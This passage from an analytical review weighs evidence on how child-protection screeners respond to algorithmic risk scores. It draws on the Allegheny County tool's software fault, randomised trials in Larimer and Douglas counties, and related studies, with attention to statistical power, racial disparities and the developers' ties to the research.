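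*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to hotline work, a randomised online study in which novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with AI predictions. With practice, they came to disagree with the predictions in much the same pattern as experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they used details in the case narrative, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on its predictions. This is evidence that people can learn to use a score as one fact among several. It doesn't show that the novices made better decisions, because the researchers deliberately avoided treating any single outcome as the correct answer, and experienced workers can be wrong too.

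There is less evidence from child protection in Europe. *Failing our youngest*, an audit of a Danish tool called Decision Support, found that the tool had never been formally evaluated and that it gave inconsistent risk scores. Inconsistent scores would make deference to the tool more harmful. However, the audit examined the algorithm rather than how caseworkers responded to it, so it does not show how common deference is.

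### From a written case to a working agency

The main advantage of written cases is that researchers can give the same child any score. In an agency, families with a score of 19 differ from families with a score of 4 in ways that workers can see, so workers would investigate more of the first group even without seeing the scores. Jonas's circumstances were identical for every participant, and random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the groups came from anything except the score and the wording around it.

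The experiments achieve that precision by removing most of what surrounds a real decision. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of machine learning in a Colorado county, describes screening teams that spend much of a five-to-ten-minute review weighing signs of danger against signs of safety, and decide after a minute or two of discussion. A colleague may know the family or object to the score, whereas Trail's participants each answered an online survey. But time pressure could make a score more tempting as a shortcut.

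Nobody in the survey could face an inquiry over Jonas's death, either, so the experiment leaves out most of the fear of blame. Other experiments can include some of it. *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*, an experiment registered for early 2025, compares prosecutors who think only they can see a defendant's risk score with prosecutors who think it is public. If the second group follows the score more closely, the likely reason is concern about how disagreeing with it would look. The same comparison with child-protection supervisors would test whether a score on file makes them less willing to close a referral.

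A short survey also can't show what happens after months of use. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems. Over time, workers may stop checking a tool they have seen perform well, or start to ignore one that keeps giving high scores to families they consider safe.

Finally, Trail tested a decision that lawyers and judges make without seeing Allegheny's scores. Trail argues that withholding the scores conflicts with lawyers' professional duties, because a score that prompted an investigation is evidence and a parent's attorney must ask for it. If courts accepted that argument, parents could challenge the score, but the judge deciding whether to remove their child would also see it.

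## Allegheny County's records before and after the tool

Trail deliberately showed lawyers scores unrelated to the child in the case. In Allegheny County, a software fault often showed working screeners a different score from the one the model should have produced during the first 17 months after the AFST went live in August 2016. The county disclosed the fault, so researchers could compare the score a screener saw, the score the family should have had, and the screener's decision. Fogliato and colleagues published a first analysis in 2020 and a longer version later.

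### A fault that showed the wrong scores

When a call came in, the tool queried county databases for facts about the family, and some of the queries wrongly returned zero. The model could score a family with four earlier referrals as if it had none, although the screener could still open the data system and read about all four. A recalculated score could also differ from the original for more ordinary reasons, such as staff later recording a different adult as the alleged perpetrator.

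At that time the score was the higher of two predictions, one for foster placement and one for another report. Under an early form of the high-risk protocol, the tool flagged a referral if any child's placement score was 18 or more, and closing that referral required a supervisor's approval.

The longer version by Fogliato and colleagues covers 10,946 referrals from this period. By their count, the displayed score was exactly right in only 22 percent of them, too low in 53 percent and too high in 24 percent, though most of the errors were small. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected a small fraction of referrals, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless they meant only the larger errors.

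Suppose the tool gives two families a score of 13. The first family's score is correct, but the second's should have been 18 because the tool missed three earlier referrals. A screener who follows the score will treat the two families alike, while one who reads the records will be more likely to investigate the second.

Screeners seem to have read the records. Fogliato and colleagues found that, among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners ordered investigations of almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators, who never saw a score, then accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15 percent of the second. This is good evidence that screeners avoided omission errors.

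The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high, which matter more for needless removals. Screeners clearly treated families whose score was too high differently from families whose score was right only when the displayed score was in the top band. This may be because a screener who opens the file can find an earlier referral that the score missed, but nothing in the file plainly shows that a score is too high.

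### Overriding the flag

Flagged referrals are the best test of deference to the tool, because screeners needed permission to override the flag. In the 2020 analysis, Fogliato and colleagues found that overrides were common, with staff closing 34 percent of all flagged referrals and 43 percent of those flagged by mistake.

But mistaken flags were rare. The longer version counts only 41, so a difference of nine percentage points is about four decisions and could easily be due to chance.

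In the longer version, Fogliato and colleagues also use a regression to compare referrals with similar correct scores and allegations, allowing for the month and the individual screener. The odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high for a referral with a mistaken flag as for a similar referral without one. Once investigated, the wrongly flagged families were less likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. Commission errors would produce this pattern of more investigations with less to act on, and the researchers report it as a "slight tendency" toward automation bias. Neither result met their standard for statistical significance, and both depend on the same 41 referrals.

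The two analyses can both be right if screeners notice part of an error and defer to the rest. For example, a family's correct score might be 15, but its referral might carry a flag by mistake. The screener may be less likely to investigate that family than one with a genuine 19, because the records look less serious, but still more likely to investigate it than a family with a 15 and no flag.

The opposite mistake was far more common. The fault hid the flag on 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had one. Screeners investigated these families at about the same rate as those whose flag appeared. The rate for both groups together rose from 65 percent before the tool to 77 percent after it, so the need for a supervisor's approval can't fully explain the increase. Most of the families with a missing flag still had fairly high scores on the screen. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest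 that the tool's arrival may have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general.

The fault did not produce errors at random, however. The researchers could partly predict them from other facts about a case, so families with wrong scores differed from families with right ones. Screeners investigated families whose displayed score was too low even more often than families with the same correct score and no error, probably because the first group was at higher risk. If so, a missing flag could have reduced investigations in that group without this being visible in the overall rate. The study therefore rules out blind obedience to the score, but it can't measure how much screeners deferred to it.

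These screeners might have done better than others would because they had access to the underlying records and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch as many errors.

### Decisions moved toward the scores

The tool changed which families the county investigated, even though staff did not follow it blindly. Fogliato and colleagues report that the investigation rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for referrals whose correct placement score was 18 or more and fell from 61 to 49 percent for all others. The overall rate fell from 63 to 57 percent. Because staff were limited, extra visits to high-scoring families probably displaced visits to other families.

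The shift looks like an effect of the tool, because the researchers found no similar change between 2015 and the first seven months of 2016, before the launch. The additional investigations also don't look wasted. The share of investigated referrals that led to services rose from 14 to 17 percent, and the share that led staff to reopen an old case rose from 11 to 16 percent. The agency makes both decisions, so these increases show that investigators agreed with the screeners more often, but they don't establish that the children needed help.

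Another way to judge deference is to ask what would have happened if every decision had followed the score. Fogliato and colleagues ranked referrals by displayed score and supposed that the county investigated the highest-scoring ones, up to the number it actually investigated.

| Share of referrals investigated | Before the tool | Screeners with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
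| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood (at least 20% of households in poverty) | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

Following the score alone would have produced a racial gap of 15 points, compared with the actual gap of 9. The gap for poorer neighbourhoods would have been 11 points instead of 1. The last two columns would match if screeners had followed only the score.

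In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues also compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone, and found that the screeners reduced racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never designed the tool to work without people. They prefer to compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made before it. That is the right comparison for a county choosing whether to adopt a tool, but the theoretical one is useful for measuring deference because it shows how far the screeners departed from the score and which families were affected.

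The data don't show why screeners departed from the score. A screener might close a high-scoring referral because the allegation is trivial, because an investigator visited last month, or because the screener wants to even out racial differences. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed the score more closely for one race than for the other. They attribute the smaller gaps to the other information screeners used.

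### The evaluation the county commissioned

Allegheny County contracted two Stanford researchers to assess the tool's first years. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children in neglect referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the four months in between, when the tool could score a family only if one of the children already had a county record.

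They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, such as services or a reopened case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a closure as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

| Share of children | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to investigation | 48.2% | 46.2% |
| Investigations counted as accurate | 42.9% | 46.6% |
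| The same, White children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| The same, Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Closures counted as accurate | 85.0% | 84.3% |

The accuracy of investigations improved a little, almost entirely for White children, and the accuracy of closures may have fallen slightly. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that about 24 more children a month had an accurate investigation. After accounting for earlier trends, they found that accuracy jumped by about 10 points at the launch and then declined by roughly half a point each month. Screeners might have followed the tool closely at first and less closely later, but the evaluation can't confirm this.

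The share of children sent to investigation was slightly lower after the tool arrived, but it had already been falling, and the decline then largely stopped. Calls were also increasing, so the number of children investigated rose even though the share fell. The evaluation's figures imply that the county investigated about 790 children a month before the tool and 860 a month with it.

If screeners had mostly deferred to the score, their decisions should have become more alike, because every screener would see the same number for the same family. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince looked at the 11 screeners who handled many calls both before and after the tool and found no significant change in consistency, though they warn that the group was probably too small to detect one. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 screeners over a longer time and found that they came to differ less in how much more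 often they investigated referrals with Black children. The change came mostly from screeners whose gaps had been unusually large.

The county also changed other practices when it launched the tool in August 2016. It had required staff to visit any household with a child under 7 before deciding whether to investigate, and it lowered that age to under 4. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began to recommend decisions themselves. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore describe their results as effects of the tool "and associated policies". But Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the launch did not coincide with any other change in how the county screened or investigated referrals. Any comparison of the periods before and after the launch may partly reflect the other changes.

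### Did more children enter foster care?

Rittenhouse and colleagues measured removals, which the 2019 evaluation had not done, in 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. For each referral, they recorded whether any child in it entered foster care within three months. Because the tool had changed over the years, they gave every referral since 2013 the score that the tool's third version would have produced.

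Investigations rose mainly among referrals with scores from 18 to 20. Before the tool, screeners investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving White children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among the highest-scoring referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of this reduction to the high-risk protocol. The software fault raises some doubt about that, because in the first 17 months screeners investigated high-risk families about equally often with and without the flag.

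Since investigators don't see the score, any effect on removals has to come through screening. To test for an effect, the researchers first compared how often neglect referrals led to removal before and after the launch. The gap between Black and White children was 3.7 points before the launch and narrowed by 1.9 points afterward.

They then used abuse referrals as a control group, because the county must investigate those whatever the score. If investigators had received new training on racial bias in 2016, for example, the gap should have narrowed after abuse referrals as well. Subtracting the change in abuse referrals from the change in neglect referrals removes such influences. The remaining narrowing was 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier gap.

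That estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 3.5 points to a very slight widening.

The 1.7-point narrowing of the removal gap is surprisingly large for an effect of screening alone. Investigated neglect referrals led to a removal within three months about 7 percentage points more often than those closed without investigation. Even if investigation caused that whole difference, a 3.3-point change in the screening gap would narrow the removal gap by only about 0.2 points. Screeners may also have changed which Black and White families they selected without changing the totals, which could add to the effect. But other changes in the county, or chance, may account for part of the 1.7 points.

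### What the coefficients say about the total

A narrower gap could mean fewer removals of Black children, more removals of White children, or both. The total could therefore have moved in either direction. The published coefficients contain some information about this, although the study was not built to measure it. Leaving out the control variables, the first comparison uses this equation:

removal = a + b × Black + c × Post + d × (Black × Post)

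Black equals 1 if the referral includes a Black child and 0 if it includes White children but no Black child. Post equals 1 after the launch and 0 before it. The change after the launch is c for White children and c + d for Black children.

Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate c, the "Post" coefficient, at 0.0149, which is statistically significant. It describes only White children, so it is not enough to show that the tool increased removals overall by 1.5 percentage points. For Black children, the estimated change is 0.0149 − 0.0190, a fall of 0.4 points.

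The full equation also has a term for each calendar year, which accounts for anything that affected 2017, 2018 or 2019 as a whole. The "Post" coefficient therefore measures only a change within 2016, the one year with months both before and after the launch. It shows that removals of White children were higher in late 2016 than expected from the earlier months and the usual seasonal pattern, but it doesn't show that they stayed higher for three years.

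The second equation adds the abuse referrals. Its "Post" coefficient, 0.0194, measures the change in removals for White children in those referrals. Removals rose by at least as much in cases where the score played no part, so the tool is unlikely to explain the increase.

The "GPS × Post" coefficient is the change for White children in neglect referrals beyond the change in abuse referrals. (GPS, or General Protective Services, is Pennsylvania's name for the neglect category.) The coefficient is 0.0006, less than a tenth of a percentage point, and is not statistically significant. Adding the 1.7-point narrowing gives the corresponding change for Black children, a fall of about 1.6 points.

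| Change in three-month removals, in percentage points | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect referrals, after the launch compared with before | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| The same change, minus the change in abuse referrals | +0.1 | −1.6 |

The method doesn't support a conclusion about the average change in removals, which the second row would put at a fall of around 0.8 points because about half the referrals involved a Black child. The method assumes that, without the tool, the racial gap would have followed the same path in neglect and abuse referrals. Estimating the average change would require the stronger assumption that removals themselves would have followed the same path in both kinds of referral. Abuse referrals were also changing. Among those involving White children, the share in which investigators substantiated nothing rose from 79 to 88 percent.

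A coefficient near zero also does not prove that nothing happened. The confidence interval for "GPS × Post" runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 1.1. Fewer than 5 percent of neglect referrals in these years led to a removal within three months, so even a half-point rise would be substantial, and the comparison could easily miss it.

Removals became less common over the decade. The study's averages imply that 6.3 percent of neglect referrals led to a removal in 2010–2014, compared with 4.7 percent from 2015 to September 2019. The second period begins well before the tool was introduced, so the decline isn't evidence that the tool reduced removals. But there is no clear sign in these records that the tool increased removals overall.

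### Removal as the measure of harm

Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that screening decisions also became more accurate. In their main definitions, a false negative is a closed referral followed by a removal within six months, and a false positive is an investigation with no removal in that time. The two errors each fell as a share of all referrals, for both Black and White children. False negatives fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals involving White children, and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children.

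The fall in false negatives came from high-scoring referrals, and part of it follows from the definition of a false negative. An investigated referral can't be a false negative, so investigating more high-scoring families will reduce the count even if screeners choose among them at random.

The high-scoring group also had more false positives, meaning that investigators visited more families without removing a child. Deference to high scores would produce that pattern, but so would a deliberate policy of checking more high-risk families. When the researchers redefined a false positive as an investigation in which no allegation was substantiated, false positives fell at every level of risk. That fall is harder to explain if screeners were sending investigators to safe families just because of the score.

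The larger problem is that the study uses removal as a proxy for harm, so it counts a screening decision as correct even if the investigator went on to remove a child who was safe at home. Even if Rittenhouse and colleagues are right that the tool did not change how often removals are mistaken, the study can't show how many removals were needed, which is what critics of the tool are asking.

Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also have a stake in the result. They developed the tool, still work with the county on other projects, and disclose interests in a company that does data analytics consulting. These ties are no reason to dismiss the findings, some of which readers can check using the published coefficients, but they make evidence from independent researchers more valuable.

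*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) uses a different measure of harm. It compares children just above the threshold for the high-risk protocol, whom the tool sends to investigation by default, with children just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any later difference between them should come from the default. Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the referral. The researchers attribute the benefit to the investigation itself, not to removal. They also found that investigations made parents more likely to go to jail.

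If this is right, an investigation that ends without a removal can still protect a child, and calling it a false positive is misleading. Fogliato and colleagues had considered the same method for their study and rejected it. Many of the facts behind a score are counts or yes-or-no items, so a family just above a cutoff may differ from one just below it in an important way, such as having one more earlier referral.

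### Independent studies from other places

Critics sometimes cite two independent studies, Parker and colleagues (2022) and Eiermann (2024), as evidence that predictive tools increase surveillance of low-income families. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* covers far more places than any study of Allegheny. It matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted a tool.

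These counties used their tools during investigations instead of at the hotline. With the most common tool, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, a predicted risk above 50 percent usually leads the caseworker to review the evidence in depth and a supervisor to review the file independently. Staff then decide whether to confirm that maltreatment occurred. They know the score when they decide, unlike the staff who make this decision in Allegheny.

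After counties adopted the tools, confirmations fell by about 1 percent overall. Eiermann found that the decline was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change for White children. Confirmations rose among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance, and among poor children more generally. The effects varied by county.

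The average therefore obscures both increases and decreases, and the critics are right that poor families saw more intervention. It is less clear whether this was automation bias. An extra review might uncover maltreatment that a caseworker had missed, or it might make staff reluctant to clear a family that the tool had flagged. If the reviews caught real maltreatment and the agency responded effectively, one might expect fewer later confirmations for the same children, but Eiermann found no such reduction. That counts somewhat against the first explanation, though agencies can also identify maltreatment correctly and then fail to stop it.

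The study by Parker and colleagues is narrower. Eiermann lists it among single-jurisdiction studies and cites it to describe how staff use the Eckerd tool. Neither study tests a hotline score like Allegheny's. A confirmation can also lead to anything from family counselling to the permanent loss of parental rights, so a rise in confirmations among poor families doesn't measure how many more of their children entered foster care.

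## Field trials of scores shown when reports are screened

Allegheny County changed other practices when it introduced its tool, so researchers can't isolate the score's effect using the county's records. A randomised trial avoids this problem. If staff can see the scores of only a randomly chosen group of families, that group should otherwise be similar to the rest, and later differences in outcomes should come from the scores. Two Colorado counties have run such trials at the screening stage, and a technical limit in another western county created something close to one.

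### The trial in Larimer County

Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children in Larimer County whose families came before a screening team between November 2020 and March 2022. The software randomly assigned each household either to a group whose scores teams could see or to a control group with no score shown. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Managers encouraged teams to check the score when it was available, but nobody faced consequences for ignoring it. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

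Children in the group with scores later had fewer of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment. They had 21 percent fewer injury admissions, 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 in the group without scores (p = 0.068, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 7 percent of the time if the scores had no effect). Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into a harm index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations more harm than other children.

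Much of the improvement was among the children who fared worst. About 1.5 percent of the control group were among the 1 percent of children in the trial who suffered the most harm, compared with about 0.6 percent of the group with scores. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it deserves less weight than its size suggests.

The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families hadn't simply started avoiding hospitals. The team tried and failed to look up the score for 11 percent of the children in the group with scores, and these children did no better than the control group. This suggests that seeing the score mattered, although the comparison is too small to confirm it.

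The main results are only just significant, so it matters how many choices the researchers made after the trial began. The AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public record of trial plans, contains the original plan of August 2020 and the later changes. In September 2022, six months after the trial ended, the researchers added a detailed list of hospital outcomes and said they were about to receive the records. They therefore chose the outcomes before seeing the results, but they had not said how they would combine the outcomes. Other reasonable ways of combining them give p-values between about 0.045 and 0.10.

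The researchers also planned to test versions of the tool that explained which facts had raised or lowered a score, but they dropped these at the request of the partner running the tool. The trial therefore can't show whether explanations make workers more or less likely to defer to the score.

### Investigations did not follow the scores

When teams saw the scores, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 30 percent, and the rate for high-scoring children did not rise. Investigation rates were nearly flat across the range of scores, with or without the tool. If the teams had deferred to the scores, they would have investigated more high-scoring children and fewer low-scoring ones than teams without scores did. Discussions also didn't become significantly shorter, as they might have if teams had let the score replace their own reading of the case.

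The flat pattern is surprising because the scores did predict later harm. Grimon and Mills point out that the current allegation, which the model leaves out, often matters more to the decision than the family's history. During the previous year, investigators had also visited 30 percent of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

An average can hide some deference to the score. One team might investigate a family because of a score of 19, while another closes a referral with the same score because an investigator has just visited, and the overall rate wouldn't reveal the first team's deference. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a general habit of following the score, but it doesn't rule out that some teams sometimes did.

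Low scores may have led teams to investigate fewer Black children. Without scores, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores about 43 percentage points more often than other children with below-median scores. With scores, the gap almost disappeared. The teams may have deferred to the low scores, or the scores may have led them to reconsider an exaggerated sense of danger. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the change was not statistically significant when Grimon and Mills used the full 1-to-20 score, as their registered plan had specified.

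### How the choice of families improved

Since the number of investigations didn't change, Grimon and Mills looked at whether teams chose different families to investigate. Their main test compares harm among the children whose referrals the teams closed. Random assignment gave the two groups of families about the same risk at the start. If children with closed referrals came to less harm in one group, that group's teams must have been better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone.

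| Test | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Later harm among children whose referrals teams closed, in standard deviations | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Share of investigated children on whom investigators found an injury | 6% | 11% |
| Earlier harm among children scoring 16 to 20: investigated minus closed | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Harm predicted from records: investigated minus closed | −0.04 | +0.03 |

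Results were better for the teams with scores in all four tests, though the first and last differences are significant only at the 10 percent level. The test based on injuries is useful because the investigators who made the injury findings did not have the score.

The third row also shows how poorly teams chose which children to investigate without scores. Among high-scoring children in the control group, those the teams investigated had *fewer* recent hospital visits suggesting maltreatment than those they left alone. The teams had no medical records, so this mistake was easy to make. Showing teams the scores eliminated the difference, but they still didn't pick out the children with the worst medical histories.

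Better choices could account for the whole fall in harm, but only if investigations help children a lot. If the closed referrals in the group with scores involved children who faced 0.06 standard deviations less harm, the investigated children must have faced about 0.14 more, because about 70 percent of referrals were closed and 30 percent investigated. Yet the overall results imply that these investigated children ended up with about 0.03 less harm than those in the control group. Investigation would therefore need to have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child when teams had scores. This is possible, and Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey's finding that investigations reduced injuries in Allegheny County makes it more plausible. It is still a large effect to expect from better screening, and all these estimates are imprecise.

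### What the teams discussed

The notes that teams typed during their meetings offer some clues about how a score could help without dictating the decision. Grimon and Mills used a language model to sort notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics could predict if a team had access to the score. Given one discussion with a score and one without, the method would correctly identify which was which about 55 times in 100, so the discussions changed only slightly.

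The researchers then searched the notes for particular words. The share of cases with mentions of siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent (p = 0.059). The share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which left teams more time to consider what had changed since the last report.

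This explanation fits the results by type of case. Almost all the reduction in harm came from more complicated referrals, such as those with uncertainty expressed in the notes, those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and those involving a child with a recent hospital visit. The scores therefore seem to have helped most in the uncertain cases where, according to McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, a recommendation is most likely to do harm.

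But the words in the notes are a rough guide to the teams' reasoning. A note that contains "prior" might record a careful comparison of old and new reports, or might just list the old ones. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that showing teams any number would have helped by prompting them to think about family history. If so, the benefit would be weak evidence about whether workers trust the model's predictions.

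### Teams compared with the score alone

No county let a computer make the decisions by itself, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if a county had done so. They ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30 percent, the same share that teams actually investigated. When the team's decision matched this rule, they could use the child's real outcome.

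The researchers had to make assumptions about cases where the team and the rule disagreed. If a team had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, the researchers assumed that the child would have done just as well without the investigation. This favours the rule, since it treats those investigations as useless. If the rule would have investigated a child whom the team left alone, the researchers subtracted a hypothetical benefit from the harm the child actually suffered, and repeated the calculation with benefits of different sizes.

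The teams with scores did slightly better than the rule for any benefit the researchers considered realistic (less than one standard deviation), but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation, which is stronger than this result alone supports. However, the rule didn't beat the teams even though the assumptions favoured it.

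Grimon and Mills also considered whether teams should have followed high scores a little more often, as Allegheny's high-risk protocol encourages screeners to do. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whose referrals were closed went on to have nearly 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, so a rule requiring investigation might have helped them. When teams could see the score, children in the same position had only about 0.1 standard deviations more harm than average (p = 0.070 for the decrease), and a mandatory rule would have sent investigators to their families for little benefit.

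Teams that did not see the scores investigated Hispanic and low-income children at about the same rates as other children with similar scores. Following the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more children in both groups, with no sign that this would have further reduced harm to them. In Allegheny, too, following the score alone would have widened the gaps by race and neighbourhood poverty. In both counties, investigations were more even across these groups because workers' decisions differed from the score.

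### Removals, corrections and ties to the developers

The trial provides much less evidence about foster care. In the control group, 3.5 percent of children entered care at some point, and the rate was 0.27 percentage points higher in the group with scores. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.2 points to a rise of about 1.7, so the scores could have done anything from reducing removals by a third to increasing them by nearly half.

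Grimon and Mills calculate that their power to detect a 15 percent change was only about 0.2, so about four out of five trials of this size would miss a real 15 percent increase in removals. They warn against reading much into the lack of a detectable effect. In Northampton County, where supervisors saw the scores at a later stage, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* did find more placements among the children at highest predicted risk.

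Some earlier results from the Larimer trial have also changed. A January 2024 abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) reported a 32 percent fall in injury hospitalisations and that teams with scores were less likely to investigate high-risk children. The February 2026 version reports a 21 percent fall and no significant change in how investigations varied with the score. Grimon and Mills explain that the earlier result about high-risk children came from including 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow group that didn't use the tool. The earlier draft therefore doesn't show that workers reacted against the scores.

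They also withdrew a claim from earlier drafts that the gaps in harm between groups of children had shrunk by a highly statistically significant amount, because the software command used for that test had mishandled the variables. The current estimates still show the gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrinking by more than half, but none of the changes is statistically significant.

The random assignment had faults. The partner's software overwrote the assignments of 238 children, and the researchers left those children out. A later correction moved 80 children from the control group into the group with scores. Even if those 80 children had suffered no harm, the estimated reduction in the harm index would still be 0.041, compared with 0.050, but the p-value would rise to about 0.10, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

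Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who built Allegheny's tool, lead the research programme that includes this trial. Vaithianathan's group at Auckland University of Technology, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, built the Larimer tool and supplied the scores and assignments. The trial's registration listed an investigator from that university until a later version removed the name. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers. Their main outcomes come from hospitals, so the developers have less influence over the results than if the trial had measured the agency's decisions.

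The setting may matter as much as who ran the study. Larimer's teams decided together and had no default rule, so the results may not apply to a screener who works alone and needs permission to override a high score.

### The trial in Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman studied a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. The county introduced it in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The centre built this tool too, but the three researchers took no part in developing it.

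The Douglas trial's procedure makes deference to the score easier to study. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three researchers, explain that the county told teams to finish their initial discussion and reach an assessment before looking at the score, and then to consider it in their final decision. If a team changed its assessment after seeing the score, the change is easier to attribute to the score than if the team had known it from the start.

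The results are closer to what critics of the tools would predict. Teams shown scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals but no more likely to close low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about visiting a family needlessly. The results would also fit if workers are blamed more for contradicting a high score than a low one.

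But the extra investigations could also have been sensible, since a high score might have led a team to notice a history it had underestimated. The change was small, and in recordings of some of the county's meetings, teams reversed a decision because of a high score in only two cases. Teams may have deferred to the score to some extent, but they did not treat it as an instruction.

The trial provides little evidence about what happened to the children afterwards, partly because of how it assigned scores. In Larimer County, each household stayed in one group. In Douglas County, access to scores was randomly assigned to each day's team, so a family might be reviewed by a team without scores in March and a team with scores in June. If half of the teams had access, a family reported three times would have an 87.5 percent chance of being reviewed at least once by a team with scores. The control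 group would gradually resemble the other group, making any lasting effect on removals or injuries harder to detect.

COVID-19 also disrupted the trial. Grimon and Mills say that this disruption and the method of assignment left the trial with too little statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes. The trial's small increase in investigations therefore can't be used to estimate extra removals.

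### Scores in the morning but not the afternoon

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a much larger set of records, about 130,000, from an unnamed county in the western United States. Each record pairs a child with a referral, and the records run from October 2020 to September 2023. The county began using a risk score in December 2021, but its computer system could display the score only in morning screening meetings. Staff signed up for meetings according to their schedules, so the same workers could see scores in one meeting and not in another.

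Comparing morning and afternoon referrals resembles a randomised trial if the two groups are otherwise alike. They had the same average score but differed in who made the reports and what the reports alleged. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48 percent of the children and afternoon teams 37 percent. Part of that gap could have existed before the tool.

The usual solution is to compare the gap between morning and afternoon before and after the tool was introduced. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge among their limitations that they couldn't do this, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning meetings from afternoon ones in the earlier period. The paper's abstract says they did use this method, so the evidence is weaker than the abstract implies.

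The main analysis compares cases by whether the team *used* the score. Using it was voluntary, so a team might have looked up the score because a case seemed worrying, and that worry could explain both the lookup and the decision. An analysis in the appendix instead compares cases by whether the score was *available*, which teams did not choose. The two analyses give different results for high-risk families. The table shows the estimated change in the investigation rate, in percentage points, after adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the type of case.

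| Risk category on the screen | Score used | Score available |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −2 | −4 |
| Low | −9 | −4 |
| Medium | −9 | −2 |
| High | −4 | +5 |
| Very high | −2 | +2 |

The last column shows that where the score was available, investigations fell somewhat for low-risk families and rose for high-risk ones, which suggests that decisions moved toward the score for both groups. The difference between the high and very low categories is statistically significant, though most of the individual changes are small and uncertain. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude instead that the tool reduced investigations of low-risk families without increasing them for high-risk ones.

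The same problem affects the paper's claim that the tool moved families onto a less intrusive track. The county can send a family to a formal investigation or to an informal assessment. When the score was available, the estimated use of informal assessment fell in every risk category, and formal investigations of high-risk families rose by about 7 percentage points.

If decisions did move toward the scores, teams could have been either deferring to them or making informed use of them. Another of the paper's tests better distinguishes the two. The screen gave each score a colour, which changed at fixed thresholds of the underlying probability. Families just below and just above a threshold have almost the same predicted risk, so the colour adds very little information. Haim and Vaithianathan found that families just inside the red "very high" category were more likely to be investigated, and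 to be investigated formally, than those just outside it in orange.

This jump is hard to justify as a sensible response to new information. It suggests that some teams treated red as a recommendation, even though the county had deliberately not attached one to any category. But the evidence is weak. Two of the other three boundaries showed no effect, and crossing from "very low" to "low" seemed to reduce investigations, which deference to the label would not explain. Running the same test on afternoon referrals, where nobody saw the colours, would help show whether the red label caused the jump or it arose by chance.

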